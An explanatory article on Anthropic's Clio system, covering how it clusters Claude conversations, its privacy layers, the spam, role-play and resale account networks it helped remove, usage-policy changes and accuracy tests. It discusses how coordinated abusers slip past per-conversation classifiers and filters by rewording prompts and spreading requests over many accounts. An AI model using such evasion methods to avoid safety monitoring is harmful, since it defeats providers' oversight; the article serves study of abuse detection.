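# Search-spam account networks on Claude and the Clio system that found them

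## How Clio groups conversations and why Anthropic built it

In late September 2024 Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, found and removed a network of automated accounts that were using Claude to mass-produce spam for search engines. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but Anthropic found the network through Clio, a system that sorts Claude conversations by topic so that staff can look at patterns of use without reading each chat.

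Two documents from December 2024 describe the system. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) is a research paper, and *Clio* (Anthropic, 2024) is a company post for general readers. Clio is short for "Claude insights and observations". Anthropic renamed the system Anthropic Insights in August 2026.

### Search spam and the single conversation

Search engine optimization (SEO) is the practice of improving a website's rank in search results. Much of it is ordinary business, such as a shop working out which words its customers type and using them on its pages. Search spam is text that someone mass-produces to raise a site's rank without trying to serve readers. Google forbids it as "scaled content abuse", and the first example it gives is using generative AI tools to make many pages that add nothing for users. The same policy covers keyword stuffing, the older practice of packing a page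 with search terms until it reads unnaturally.

These definitions depend on purpose and scale, which a single request to a chatbot doesn't show. A person who asks Claude for forty keywords about garden sheds may own a shed shop or may be producing content for a spam site, and both requests can be worded identically. *Clio* (Willison, 2024), a blog post on the system, lists digital marketing and SEO at 3.7% of Claude conversations, so a filter that flagged every keyword request would flag many marketers doing ordinary work.

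Anthropic's main automated defence works on individual conversations. *Building safeguards for Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the company's safety classifiers as Claude models, prompted or specially trained, that detect specific types of violation in real time. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues) describes two weaknesses of such classifiers. The first is that a classifier reduces each interaction to a number, which misses any harm that appears only across many interactions. In the paper's example, a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website could be testing the site's design or making one of thousands of clicks in a scheme to defraud advertisers. Adding up an account's scores does not help if every score is close to zero. The second weakness is that people have to think of a harm before they can train a classifier to find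 it. Axios' *Anthropic's new weapon to detect abuse* (2024) reported that Anthropic calls classifiers and keyword filters "top-down" and Clio "bottom-up".

Sumers and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, offered a partial remedy. Their system summarises individual interactions and then summarises the summaries, usually for one user at a time. That can expose a click farm run from a single account. A network that spreads its requests over hundreds of accounts would leave little evidence in each one. Finding it requires comparing accounts, a task they assign to Clio.

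Such a comparison means processing everyone's conversations, including those of people who have done nothing wrong. Tamkin and colleagues give four reasons why providers had published so little about how people use their models: users confide sensitive personal and business matters, reading chats can distress the reviewers, usage data can help competitors, and people send millions of messages a day. Anthropic built Clio partly for enforcement and partly to learn what people do with Claude, and much of the paper reports the topics of a million ordinary conversations.

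### From conversation to map

Clio starts with a sample of conversations, typically a random one. Anthropic staff can also narrow the sample by topic first. Before the 2024 US elections, for example, they had Claude keep only conversations that touched on American politics or voting, then ran Clio on those.

Clio then extracts facets from each conversation, which are attributes such as the topic, the language or the number of turns. Code can count the turns, but for the other facets a model reads the transcript and answers a question about it. In the 2024 system, the model was Claude 3 Haiku and the most important question was "What is the user's overall request for the assistant?" The model had to answer in English whatever the language of the chat, use at most two sentences, and assume neither good nor bad faith.

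Next, a separate language model turns each summary into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning. Summaries with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. Because the embedding comes from the summary and not from the raw chat, which conversations count as similar depends on the question the summary answers. A question about topic groups conversations by topic, while one about the user's prompting style, an alternative that Tamkin and colleagues mention, would group similarly constructed prompts even if their subjects differed.

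An algorithm called k-means then divides these points into k groups, or clusters, where k is a number that staff choose in advance. It places k centres among the points and assigns each point to the nearest centre. It moves each centre to the average position of its points, reassigns the points, and repeats until nothing changes. Each round reduces, or at least does not increase, the total squared distance between the points and their centres:

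$$\sum_i \lVert x_i - \mu_{c(i)} \rVert^2$$

Here $x_i$ is the embedding of conversation $i$, and $\mu_{c(i)}$ is the centre of the cluster that contains it.

K-means assigns every conversation to a cluster, but Tamkin and colleagues describe conversation types as a continuum rather than separate groups, so the boundaries between clusters may not exist in the data. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), two runs on the same data will produce different clusters. Each conversation also goes into only one cluster, although the company estimates that roughly 10% of conversations on Claude.ai, its chat site, span several topics.

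The choice of k matters a good deal for catching abuse. A modest spam network gets grouped with legitimate marketers when there are only a few large clusters, but may get its own cluster when there are thousands of small ones. Tamkin and colleagues withhold the values they use because an abuser could use them to work out how much coordinated activity would go unnoticed as a distinct cluster.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which costs more than Haiku, names each cluster. It reads 50 random summaries from the cluster and the 50 nearest summaries outside it, then writes a two-sentence description and a title of at most ten words that distinguishes the cluster from its neighbours. The sample titles in its instructions include "Generate blog spam for gambling websites".

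Thousands of titles are still too many to browse, so Clio organises them into a hierarchy. It embeds the titles and descriptions and groups them into neighbourhoods of about 40 clusters. Claude proposes broader categories for each neighbourhood, merges the duplicates, assigns every cluster to a parent, and renames each parent to fit the clusters assigned to it. The process repeats until a manageable number of top-level categories remains. The paper traces some real conversations from WildChat, a public dataset, through these levels. In one, a user wanted a caption for a video about why small businesses should use video marketing. Clio placed it in "Create engaging social media captions for diverse topics", under a category for social media content, which is itself under one for digital marketing.

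Analysts see the result as a tree of categories or as a two-dimensional map on which related clusters lie near each other. They can zoom in and colour the clusters by another facet, such as the share of requests Claude refused. Tamkin and colleagues imagine an analyst who opens the "Writing" region, notices a large cluster titled "Formulaic content generation for SEO" and flags it for review.

Clio is cheap to run. The paper estimates a cost of $48.81 for 100,000 conversations, or about a twentieth of a cent each, assuming 2024 prices and an average conversation length of 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes). Extracting the facets accounts for $45.00 of that, because it is the only step in which a model reads every conversation in full. Generating cluster titles costs $3.75, and building the hierarchy costs $0.06.

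### An invented example

Suppose five accounts send Claude the requests in the table below. All the data are invented, and each embedding has two numbers instead of the 768 in a real one.

| | Request | Summary | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Give me 40 keywords for a page selling garden sheds | Generate search keywords about garden sheds | (9, 1) |
| B | what would someone type into google to find a wooden shed | Suggest search terms for garden sheds | (8, 2) |
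| C | Necesito palabras clave para casetas de jardín | Generate search keywords about garden sheds, in Spanish | (9, 3) |
| D | Long-tail phrases, outdoor storage buildings, comma separated | List search phrases for garden storage sheds | (10, 2) |
| E | How do I stop my shed roof leaking? | Advise on repairing a leaking shed roof | (2, 8) |

A filter that looks for the exact words "keywords" and "garden sheds" catches only A. A looser filter for "shed" catches A and B but misses C and D, and it also catches E, which is about a wet floor rather than search engines. An abuser can evade either filter by using software to reword each request. The summaries remove most of that variation. The Spanish request becomes an English sentence, D's clipped list becomes a plain statement of what the user wants, and the four keyword requests end up with nearly identical summaries.

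Suppose k is two and the centres start on A and B. A and D are nearer to the first centre, and B, C and E to the second. The centres move to the averages of their groups, (9.5, 1.5) and roughly (6.3, 4.3). B and C are now closer to the first centre, so they join its group. The new averages are (9, 2) and (2, 8). No point changes group again, and the algorithm stops with the four keyword requests in one cluster and the leaking roof in the other.

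Tamkin and colleagues report the same advantage in practice, since several of the abuse attempts they found used formats that would have evaded simple string matching. But the cluster in the example would include an honest shed dealer as readily as a spammer. It shows that many accounts make similar requests, but someone would have to examine the accounts themselves to establish that one operator is behind them. A single operator behind them would make this coordinated abuse, the use of several accounts together in a way the provider forbids.

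### Four layers of privacy protection

When Anthropic researches usage, it wants to learn about the clusters, not the people in them. It treats details as private if they point to an individual, a small group or a particular organisation, such as a village of 100 people or a business of 15. Tamkin and colleagues say that formal mathematical guarantees of privacy are hard to apply to a system that writes free text. They instead use four imperfect layers of protection, hoping that one will catch what another misses.

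1. **Conversation summaries.** The model that writes each summary has instructions to leave out names, locations, phone numbers and all other proper nouns.
2. **Aggregation thresholds.** Clio keeps a cluster only if it contains a minimum number of conversations and a minimum number of different accounts.
3. **Cluster descriptions.** The model that names and describes a cluster has instructions to leave out private information as well.
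4. **A final model check.** Another prompted model reads the finished descriptions, and Clio removes any cluster whose description still contains private information.

The paper does not give the thresholds. Willison reported a goal of at least 1,000 users per cluster. Anthropic says that by 2026 the system was merging some clusters that were too small instead of dropping them.

Three of the four layers depend on a language model following instructions or judging text correctly. The fourth, the thresholds, relies on counting. The thresholds also make enforcement harder, because a rule that hides any topic raised by only a handful of accounts also hides a spam ring of that size.

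### The research version and the safety version

Anthropic therefore runs Clio in two forms. The research version applies all four layers, and the staff who use it see only group descriptions and totals. The safety version omits the aggregation thresholds and the final check, and its results can be traced to individual accounts. Tamkin and colleagues disclose this, and Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* also tells customers that the company uses "a different version" of Clio for safety, with access for a small number of authorised staff. When a cluster looks suspicious, designated members of the enforcement team can read its conversations.

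Anthropic used the safety version against the spam accounts. The paper's main description of Clio, as a system that spares people from reading raw conversations, fits the research version well, but it fits the safety version only until someone flags a cluster. The paper's privacy tests also fit the safety version less well, because they measure how much private information survives the protective layers, and the safety version lacks two of those layers.

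The two forms are connected. When a research run finds a cluster that describes forbidden use, Anthropic passes the aggregated data to its Safeguards team, which is responsible for preventing misuse (Anthropic, 2026). The data describes the group without listing accounts, but investigators can use it to decide where to look.

The two versions also draw on different traffic. All the results in the 2024 paper come from the Free and Pro tiers of Claude.ai. They exclude business customers, who use Team and Enterprise plans or the API, the interface through which other software sends requests to Claude. Safety runs also cover a subset of the traffic on Anthropic's own API, but the paper does not include those results. Clio excludes some accounts entirely, including those of trusted organisations whose agreements bar Anthropic from retaining their data.

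## The account networks Anthropic reported and removed

Tamkin and colleagues describe three groups of accounts that Anthropic found with the safety version of Clio and removed. One group made search spam, another ran sexual role-play, and the third resold access to Claude. Each description is only a few sentences long, and almost everything else known about the cases comes from Anthropic's post or press reports that rely on the company.

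### The search-spam network

Clio clustered a large number of conversations together because many different accounts were asking for search keywords about the same topic. None of the conversations broke the Usage Policy, Anthropic's rules for what people may do with Claude. Staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were engaged in coordinated abuse and removed them. Tamkin and colleagues also report that the accounts were automated and were "attempting to abuse the free version of Claude.ai" to generate spam.

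According to Anthropic's post, which is also the source of the late-September date, the accounts used similar prompt structures. A day later, the technology newsletter Platformer reported in *How Claude uses AI to identify new threats* (2024) that the accounts' prompts were carefully worded, apparently to escape Anthropic's normal filters.

The paper and the post describe the case slightly differently. Lists of keywords are used to make search spam, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the accounts also had Claude write the pages. The word "attempting" leaves open whether any spam reached the web. The paper and the post also differ on how the accounts resembled each other, with one describing a shared subject and the other describing prompts with a similar form. Clio's summaries usually keep the subject of a conversation and drop most of the phrasing, so staff may have noticed the similar prompts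 only when they read the conversations.

Platformer's detail about careful wording, which neither Anthropic document mentions, is the only published hint that the operators were trying to hide. It is compatible with the claim that no conversation broke the rules. But careful wording alone is weak evidence of evasion, because honest marketers send similar requests.

Anthropic does not say why the networks used so many accounts. Free accounts have usage limits, so someone who wants a lot of text without paying has an obvious reason to open more of them.

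### Role-play and resale

In the role-play case, many accounts systematically used the same complex prompt structure to engage Claude in sexually explicit scenes. Unlike a keyword request, each of these conversations broke the Usage Policy by itself, since the policy bans sexually explicit content. Tamkin and colleagues say that Anthropic removed the accounts because they were acting together, not because of what they wrote. The company generally doesn't ban an account for a single violation, so a lone user with one explicit conversation would normally have kept access.

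Hundreds of unconnected accounts could use the same prompt, because people share popular prompts on forums. An identical prompt therefore doesn't prove that a single operator ran the accounts. Anthropic's staff had to find evidence of coordination in the accounts themselves, and the company hasn't described what they found.

The resale case is the least detailed of the three. A reseller holds accounts with Claude and charges other people to send requests through them. Tamkin and colleagues write that Clio revealed heavy traffic from several accounts that suggested policy violations, and that further investigation showed the accounts were selling unauthorised access. They don't explain how Clio helped. A reseller's customers presumably ask about many topics, so grouping by topic would tend to scatter their conversations. The volume of traffic may have been the better clue, and simpler tools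 can measure that.

### From a suspicious cluster to a ban

In all three cases, after a cluster looked suspicious, a small number of designated Trust and Safety staff read the conversations in what the paper calls a secure environment. They then investigated the accounts and removed those they judged to have violated the Usage Policy.

During the monitoring before the 2024 US elections, when staff found a worrying cluster, they often ran Clio again before reading a limited number of conversations and deciding whether to remove anyone. Most of the election-related activity they removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which Anthropic's rules prohibited at the time.

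Anthropic said it took no automated action against accounts based on Clio clusters alone. Tamkin and colleagues call the system's output preliminary and warn that automatic bans could affect innocent users, such as a shed dealer whose keyword requests land in the same cluster as a spam ring's.

That assurance described practice in December 2024, when Anthropic was still introducing Clio across its enforcement systems. Clio's role grew afterwards. *It's their job to keep AI from destroying everything* (Field, 2025), a Verge profile of the Anthropic team behind Clio, quotes Miles McCain, who built the system, as saying it became an "important part of our safety monitoring stack."

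### Whether the existing classifiers missed the spam

According to Axios, Anthropic said Clio had identified malicious uses that the company's top-down tools had not. Field wrote that Anthropic's safety classifiers hadn't detected the spam network.

Anthropic's own documents claim less about this network. The paper's remark about evading string matching applies to "several" unspecified abuse attempts, and string matching is much cruder than a classifier. The company post says that such patterns are invisible in individual conversations and might evade "simpler detection methods". Neither document gives classifier scores for the network's conversations. The paper does compare Clio with the classifiers on a random sample of chats, but its examples of harmful content that the classifiers under-flagged are explicit translations, extreme fiction and role-play, not spam.

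Field's claim is probably true, though "missed" suggests a mistake. If no single conversation broke the rules, a classifier that checked them one at a time should have passed them all. Knowing how often the classifiers flagged the network's conversations, and how often they flag ordinary marketing requests, would settle most of the remaining questions. It would also help to know whether another defence, such as a check for automated sign-ups, had already flagged any of the accounts.

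Field also reports that the research led Anthropic to step up its detection of coordinated misuse "at the individual conversation level". This is puzzling because the spam conversations looked harmless individually. Possibly, once staff have uncovered one network, they know what its prompts look like and can build a filter to detect the next one.

### What Anthropic has not disclosed

Anthropic described the cluster as "large" but has not published the number of spam accounts it removed, how long they had been active or how much text they produced. It also hasn't identified the operators, the topic of the keywords or the websites that used them. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the spam affected anyone's search results.

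Anthropic also doesn't say how many accounts in the cluster its staff examined and cleared, how many they removed by mistake, or whether anyone appealed. The number cleared would be the most useful of these, because clearing a good share of the accounts would suggest that the manual review was separating spammers from legitimate shopkeepers. If staff removed every account, either the cluster contained unusually few legitimate users or the review was cursory.

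### The rules in 2024 and 2026

Anthropic's ban on spam is older than Clio. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) prohibited helping to generate or distribute spam, but had no clause about using several accounts together. Its *Usage Policy* (2024), in effect from 6 June, added a ban on coordinating malicious activity across accounts, including creating accounts to avoid detection and generating "identical or similar prompts that otherwise violate our Usage Policy". It also banned automated account creation and "spammy behavior".

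Anthropic revised the policy again on 26 June 2024, according to the version history in Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, an article on the marketing news site PPC Land. That revision was the one in force when Anthropic removed the spam network. If it kept the clauses of 6 June, they fit the three cases unevenly:

- **Role-play.** The clause on identical prompts fits almost perfectly, because the prompts asked for content that the policy banned anyway.
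- **Search spam.** The same clause doesn't fit, since by Anthropic's account the keyword prompts did not "otherwise violate" anything. The company must have relied on the wording about avoiding detection, on the rule against automation or on the spam ban itself, once investigators had worked out what the keywords were for. It hasn't said which.
- **Resale.** The paper and the company post both say that resale violated the Usage Policy, but neither cites a clause. The text of 6 June doesn't ban resale by name, and its nearest clause concerns giving access to people in unsupported locations.

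The current version, Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, took effect on 12 November 2026. It names unauthorised resale and adds a rule much closer to search spam. Users may not manipulate search engines' or AI systems' sources by seeding them with content that "misrepresents its origin, authorship, or independence". The policy's example is a network of sites that pose as unaffiliated sources and corroborate the same claims. Another clause forbids spreading content through supposedly independent websites to hide a common source.

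Both rules apply only when someone deceives others about who is behind the content. They would not cover a person who fills a single, openly owned site with thousands of worthless pages, though the general ban on spam still would.

The threshold for enforcement has also changed. Previously, Anthropic could throttle, suspend or terminate access if it "learned" of a violation. Now it can act if it "suspects" that one may have occurred, and it has two milder options, a warning and a limit on use. Rijo compares the two texts and points out that the change affects every customer.

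The new text matters especially for cluster-based detection because it would let Anthropic restrict a whole group of accounts before it finishes reviewing them. Hundreds of accounts making nearly the same request are good grounds for suspecting a violation, but they don't establish one until someone examines the accounts. The policy sets out Anthropic's powers but not its procedure, so it doesn't show whether the company acts this early. The milder options also make errors less harmful, since a wrongly suspected marketer can recover from a warning more easily than from a ban.

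### Networks in later reports

Anthropic has since described other networks in its threat reports, often in far more detail. *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) covers an operator who sold political influence to clients in several countries. The operator used Claude to run more than 100 fake accounts on X and Facebook. Claude helped write their comments and decided whether each account should like, share, answer or ignore a given post. The fake accounts engaged with tens of thousands of real ones, but nothing they posted went viral.

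Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) includes a case that more closely resembles the spam network in its use of Claude accounts. One person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts to avoid usage limits and detection while producing fake political news in Bengali. A custom program requested fixed batches of 15 headlines, three stories and 15 prompts for image generators. It produced at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories in total, which is about 100 batches, or between three and four per account. That is little activity for any one account, but in this case the content was incriminating by itself because the program was named "fake_news_3.py".

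The same report describes a French advertising agency whose aims were closer to those of search spammers. It ran about 70 invented news sites and had Claude write or rewrite articles to raise the sites' standing with search engines. Each article had to meet exact character limits and contain three or four internal links. The agency did all of this through a single Claude account, so a summary of that account's activity could have exposed the pattern without any comparison between users.

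Resale of access to Claude has become the largest problem of this kind. Anthropic describes proxy services that open thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards, then pass other people's requests through them. In one case, the Chinese AI company Moonshot used 5,380 fraudulent accounts to forward almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days. That averages fewer than six requests per account per day, which is less than many ordinary users send.

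| Network | Claude accounts | Reported scale | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search spam (2024) | Many; number not published | Not published | Not published |
| Political influence service (2025 report) | Not published | Over 100 social media bots | Not named |
| Bengali fake news (2026 report) | 29 | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories | One person in Gaibandha District, Bangladesh |
| Invented news sites (2026 report) | 1 | At least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages | LKM Company, France |
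| Forwarded customer requests (2026 report) | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 requests in ten days | Moonshot AI, China |

The figures for 2026 suggest that Anthropic could have published at least a count of the spam accounts in 2024 without revealing how it found them.

Anthropic gives Clio more credit in some reports than in others. In a 2025 report, it said that Clio, hierarchical summarization and classifiers had together allowed staff to detect, investigate and ban the accounts described there. Because that statement covers all the cases together, it doesn't show which method led investigators to the influence service.

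Anthropic gives less detail about how it found the 2026 cases. It attributes the discovery of the Bengali network to "internal investigations" and that of the invented news sites to continuing work on influence operations in the region. It says it detects proxy services using account metadata, signs of irregular activity and purpose-built classifiers, and that its systems can require suspicious accounts to prove their identity. *Threat Intelligence*, Anthropic's web page on how its investigators work, lists "detection tools" alongside tips from partners and public sources. None of these descriptions mentions Clio or its newer name, Anthropic Insights, although the unnamed detection tools may well include it.

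## Tests of how well Clio finds misuse

Most published evidence on Clio's accuracy comes from tests Anthropic ran itself in 2024. Tamkin and colleagues checked whether Clio sorts conversations into the right topics and compared a model's harm ratings with the output of Anthropic's safety classifiers. They planned to move Clio to newer Claude models as these appeared, so the 2024 figures may understate the current system's accuracy.

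### Synthetic conversations with known topics

Nobody knows the true mix of topics in real traffic, so the largest test used 19,476 invented conversations. Staff chose 20 broad categories, such as financial planning and theological questions. A version of Claude trained only to be helpful divided each category into narrower subjects. Claude then wrote opening messages in 15 languages, varying their length and tone, and continued each conversation as if answering a real user.

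Clio summarised and clustered these conversations without access to the categories. It then assigned each cluster to one of the 20 categories, and a conversation counted as correct if its cluster was assigned to the category it came from. Clio placed 94% of the conversations correctly, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy ranged from 92.7% in Georgian to 95.4% in English.

On a further 19,488 invented conversations about 18 worrying topics, including illegal drug manufacture and dangerous home medical procedures, accuracy fell to 84%. Tamkin and colleagues attribute the drop to Claude's evasiveness, which worsened both the conversations and the analysis of them, and to overlap between categories such as conspiracy theories and pseudoscientific health advice. Both explanations are plausible, but categories of real abuse also overlap.

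The test was easier than real traffic in at least two ways. Claude models both wrote and analysed the conversations, which were probably tidier than what people type. Each category was also large, at about 1,000 conversations, or roughly 5% of the data. A network that sent 300 of a million sampled requests would make up 0.03%, so recovering large, evenly sized topics is weak evidence that Clio would give such a network its own cluster.

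When Clio also generated the top-level categories, most were sensible but some were useless. For example, it filed many questions about geopolitics under "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues".

### The manual review

Anthropic staff also checked Clio's work on real conversations. About half were random Free and Pro chats, and half were chats that the company's safety tools had flagged.

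| What staff checked | Amount | Accurate, random chats | Accurate, flagged chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation summaries | 200 summaries | 93% | 98% |
| Cluster titles | 183 clusters | 99% | 96% |
| Titles of higher-level categories | 183 categories | 95% | 99% |

Overall, 96% of the summaries were accurate. Most of the errors came from long conversations on several topics, where the summary left out some of the requests. The summaries usually included the more harmful requests, which may be why they were more accurate for flagged conversations. Cluster titles were slightly less accurate for flagged conversations because some were too vague about the type of harm.

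Staff also reviewed 5,904 individual cluster assignments. On average, about 3% of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there. Many of these errors were subtle. For example, a request to analyse a stock was placed in a cluster about business case studies.

In a cluster of 1,000 conversations, 3% is 30. If each conversation came from a different account, automatically banning the whole cluster would remove 30 people who hadn't clearly made the kind of request its title describes. Some of the other 970 would also be innocent. If 200 of them were honest shed dealers, the ban would remove 230 innocent customers. Better clustering could keep the 30 out of the cluster but not the 200, so a person has to examine the accounts before a ban.

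The 3% also counts only conversations that were in the wrong cluster, not ones missing from the right one. Suppose a network has 500 accounts with one conversation each, and Clio puts 300 of those conversations in one cluster and scatters the other 200 among ordinary marketing clusters. The cluster of 300 would get a perfect score in the review. The review measured precision (the share of a cluster's conversations that belong in it) but not recall (the share of the conversations belonging in a cluster that Clio put there).

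### The comparison with safety classifiers

Tamkin and colleagues also used Clio to look for mistakes by Anthropic's safety classifiers in a random sample of 500,000 conversations from 31 October to 13 November 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave each conversation a concern score from 1 (such as a friendly chat about favourite books) to 5 (such as an explicit threat of violence). The team then compared each cluster's average score with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged.

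The correlation between the two measures across clusters was 0.71, where 1 would mean they rose together in a perfect straight line and 0 would mean no linear relationship. The square of 0.71 is 0.50, so a straight line accounts for about half of the variation between clusters. One of the two measures is probably wrong for the clusters furthest from the line.

Some clusters had high concern scores but few flags, which suggests false negatives. The classifiers often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text, even though Anthropic's rules forbid such translations. They flagged 60% of conversations in a cluster about uncensored novels with extreme sexual and violent content, and only 31% in another about unconstrained role-play with sensitive themes.

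Other clusters had many flags and low concern scores, which suggests false positives. These included requests for help with résumés and job applications, which the classifiers may have flagged because they contain personal details that also appear when someone is tracking a person. The classifiers also flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures and programming questions close to computer security. Finding these errors seems a good use of Clio, since it can expose a category of mistakes that would be tedious to find one chat at a time.

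But the concern score is a model's judgment, and the comparison uses it as the ground truth. Tamkin and colleagues justify this with a check on the 200 conversations from the manual review, where the model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.84 with human ratings. A rank correlation measures only whether the two put conversations in a similar order, so it could be high even if the model's scores were consistently too harsh. Half of those conversations had also set off a safety tool already, which makes agreement easier because it is simpler to rank a threat above a recipe than to rank two borderline stories.

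The method also finds only cases where the concern score and the classifiers disagree. A request for keywords about garden sheds would presumably get a concern score of 1 and no flag, so the classifiers would appear to have judged a cluster of spammers' requests correctly. The useful clue in the search-spam case was that so many accounts asked for the same thing, and neither measure takes that into account.

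### Anthropic's 2026 guidance on reading clusters

In August 2026 Anthropic published advice on interpreting clusters, originally written for outside researchers in a pilot that year. The advice is more cautious than the 2024 paper. In it, Anthropic warns that cluster names and descriptions sometimes "assume the worst", partly because the prompts put recall ahead of precision. The instructions for naming categories give a slight preference to names that clearly describe harmful behaviour, and Claude tends to mention even minor problems. Ordinary legal guidance can therefore be labelled "uncredentialed legal advice", and a correct answer given without hedging can be labelled "overconfidence".

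This bias is reasonable for enforcement as long as someone checks the results, because a false alarm takes some of a reviewer's time, while a missed network keeps operating. But it also means that a cluster's alarming title is weak evidence against the accounts in it. Anthropic says that a title can be more severe than the typical conversation in its cluster, and it strongly advises against using clusters to measure how common a harm is.

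The wording of the question also affects the results. If researchers ask Claude to identify a problem in every conversation, it will find one in each, so Anthropic recommends allowing an answer such as "nothing notable". Some questions that had worked on the public WildChat data produced misleading categories on real Claude traffic, according to the post that introduced the pilot (Anthropic, 2026). Such errors are hard to catch in the research version because nobody can read the underlying chats. Staff using the safety version can read them, which helps with false alarms but not with conversations that never reached a suspicious cluster.

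The 2024 accuracy figures cover questions about a conversation's topic. Anthropic also says in the guidance that nobody should cite them for clusters based on Claude's behaviour or a user's emotional state.

Small changes in how Claude words its summaries can split one topic across several clusters, and a small topic can be grouped with others. Because the clusters differ from run to run, a network might stand out in one run and be mixed in with other chats in the next. Roughly 10% of chats also span several topics, and one that moves from a recipe to keywords about sheds may be filed under recipes. Repeated runs would give investigators more chances to notice a network, though Anthropic hasn't said whether they do this.

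### Coordinated accounts and rare misuse

None of these tests measures whether Clio can find coordinated accounts. The synthetic conversations were not tied to accounts, and the manual review checked whether conversations matched a topic, not whether the same people had sent them. The paper describes three groups that Clio helped to find but gives no detection rate, so those could have been most of the networks on Claude in 2024 or a small fraction.

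Anthropic could estimate the rate by adding simulated networks of different sizes to a sample of real traffic and recording how often analysts noticed them. It has run a related test on Clio's companion system, hierarchical summarization. Sumers and colleagues compared that system's harm ratings with human judgments and calculated precision and recall, but they didn't publish the figures.

Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio finds patterns only across many conversations and is not useful for spotting a single example of extreme misuse. A single request for help with a weapon doesn't form a cluster, so a classifier that checks every conversation is the better tool for finding it. Sampling also makes small networks harder to find. If Clio analysed one conversation in a hundred, a network that sent 500 requests would contribute about five to the sample. Tamkin and colleagues also warn that Clio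 cannot prove that a kind of abuse is absent.

Outside researchers have since tested how well Clio's method groups texts, but not how well it detects misuse. In *CALLIOPE*, Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues (2026) built their own version of Clio with Google's Gemini models and compared it with two other systems on six datasets, including banking queries and film reviews. None of the datasets contains account networks. In one test, a judge had to pick the one text out of six that came from a different cluster. The researchers argue that Clio's pipeline loses information when it turns a summary into an embedding.

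### Studies of detection across accounts

Researchers have measured detection across accounts using systems other than Clio. Much of the earlier work avoided this problem. The defence in *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025), for example, depends on the provider being able to link an attacker's activity to a stable identifier such as one account.

In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) studied cyberattacks that an attacker splits into harmless-looking tasks and spreads over many accounts. Their monitor gives each request a suspicion score and clusters it with similar requests from other users. If a cluster collects enough suspicious requests, a language model reads them together. The researchers rejected Clio's approach of periodically clustering all conversations as too slow and expensive to stop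 an attack in progress.

Brown and colleagues tested the monitor in simulated traffic. With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, it caught 81% to 87% of the attacks and wrongly blocked 2.4% to 3.1% of harmless conversations. A monitor that read one conversation at a time caught 75% and wrongly blocked a similar share. With a hundred harmless conversations for every harmful one, the first monitor caught 66% and the second 55%, and both wrongly blocked about 1.5%. Brown and colleagues report that the advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows very large, although the gap is about the same in these two comparisons.

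Comparing accounts clearly helped, but it might not help with search spam, because the monitor adds up weak signs of suspicion and a keyword request may give none.

*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) is the closest match to the spam problem, because its method doesn't need any single request to look harmful. Khilar studied campaigns that collect a model's answers through many accounts to train a copy of it. The monitor builds a topic profile of each account from the embeddings of its requests, then looks for groups of accounts whose profiles differ from recent traffic in the same way. Khilar added 50 simulated campaign accounts to real WildChat logs, treating each anonymised internet address in the logs as an account.

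In tests on 17 weeks of data not used to design the monitor, three versions caught simple campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks and raised false alarms in about 2%. In earlier tests, monitors that checked each account separately had caught almost none. At least 94% of the accounts listed in one version's alerts belonged to the campaign, but the alerts listed only 12% to 31% of the campaign's accounts.

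These results came from small populations, in which the campaign made up 14% to 50% of the accounts. When the campaign's share was 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that caught campaigns reliably with few false alarms. A campaign of 50 accounts among 100,000 would have a share of 0.05%.

Harmless groups caused trouble as well. When Khilar simulated a few accounts working through a standard set of maths problems, as a customer testing a model might, they set off one version of the monitor in about 80% of weeks. Khilar proves a general limit that explains why this matters. Suppose an innocent group whose requests look exactly like a campaign's turns up in a fraction $\pi$ of weeks. A detector that catches the campaign with probability $p$ must also flag the innocent group with probability $p$, which produces false alarms in a fraction $\pi p$ of weeks. If the provider will accept false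 alarms in at most a fraction $\alpha$ of weeks, then

$$p \le \frac{\alpha}{\pi}$$

If a crowd of honest shed dealers appears one week in ten and the provider tolerates false alarms in at most 1% of weeks, a detector that uses only the requests can catch a spam ring whose requests are identical to the dealers' at most 10% of the time.

Investigators can get around this limit with other evidence about the accounts. When Khilar gave the system 30% of a campaign's accounts, as if investigators had already linked them through payment or network records, it found 96% to 100% of the whole campaign. The test assumed investigators knew the campaign's size, and it used alarm thresholds more favourable than a provider could set in advance.

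## Privacy tests and the dispute over analysing conversations

All the published privacy tests of Clio concern the research version. The safety version raises a different problem because Anthropic built it so that staff could trace its findings back to accounts.

### Anthropic's 2024 audit

Tamkin and colleagues measured how much private information remained after each stage of Clio. A prompted model, called the privacy auditor, graded text from 1 to 5. Text graded 1 could identify an individual, and text graded 2 could identify a small group or an organisation, as in a request for a jingle for a named startup. Text graded 3 narrowed the possibilities to a few thousand people, as in an invitation to visit family in Springfield, Ohio. The team considered grades of 3 and above acceptable.

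About 10% of raw conversations scored 1 or 2, compared with 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions, almost all of which scored 5. The paper's text gives the sample as 5,000 conversations, but its table of experiments lists 25,000.

A result of zero is less precise than it looks, because a sample yields far fewer descriptions than conversations. The paper's cost estimate assumes 100 conversations per cluster, so 5,000 conversations would produce about 50 descriptions. If none of those 50 contained anything private, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%.

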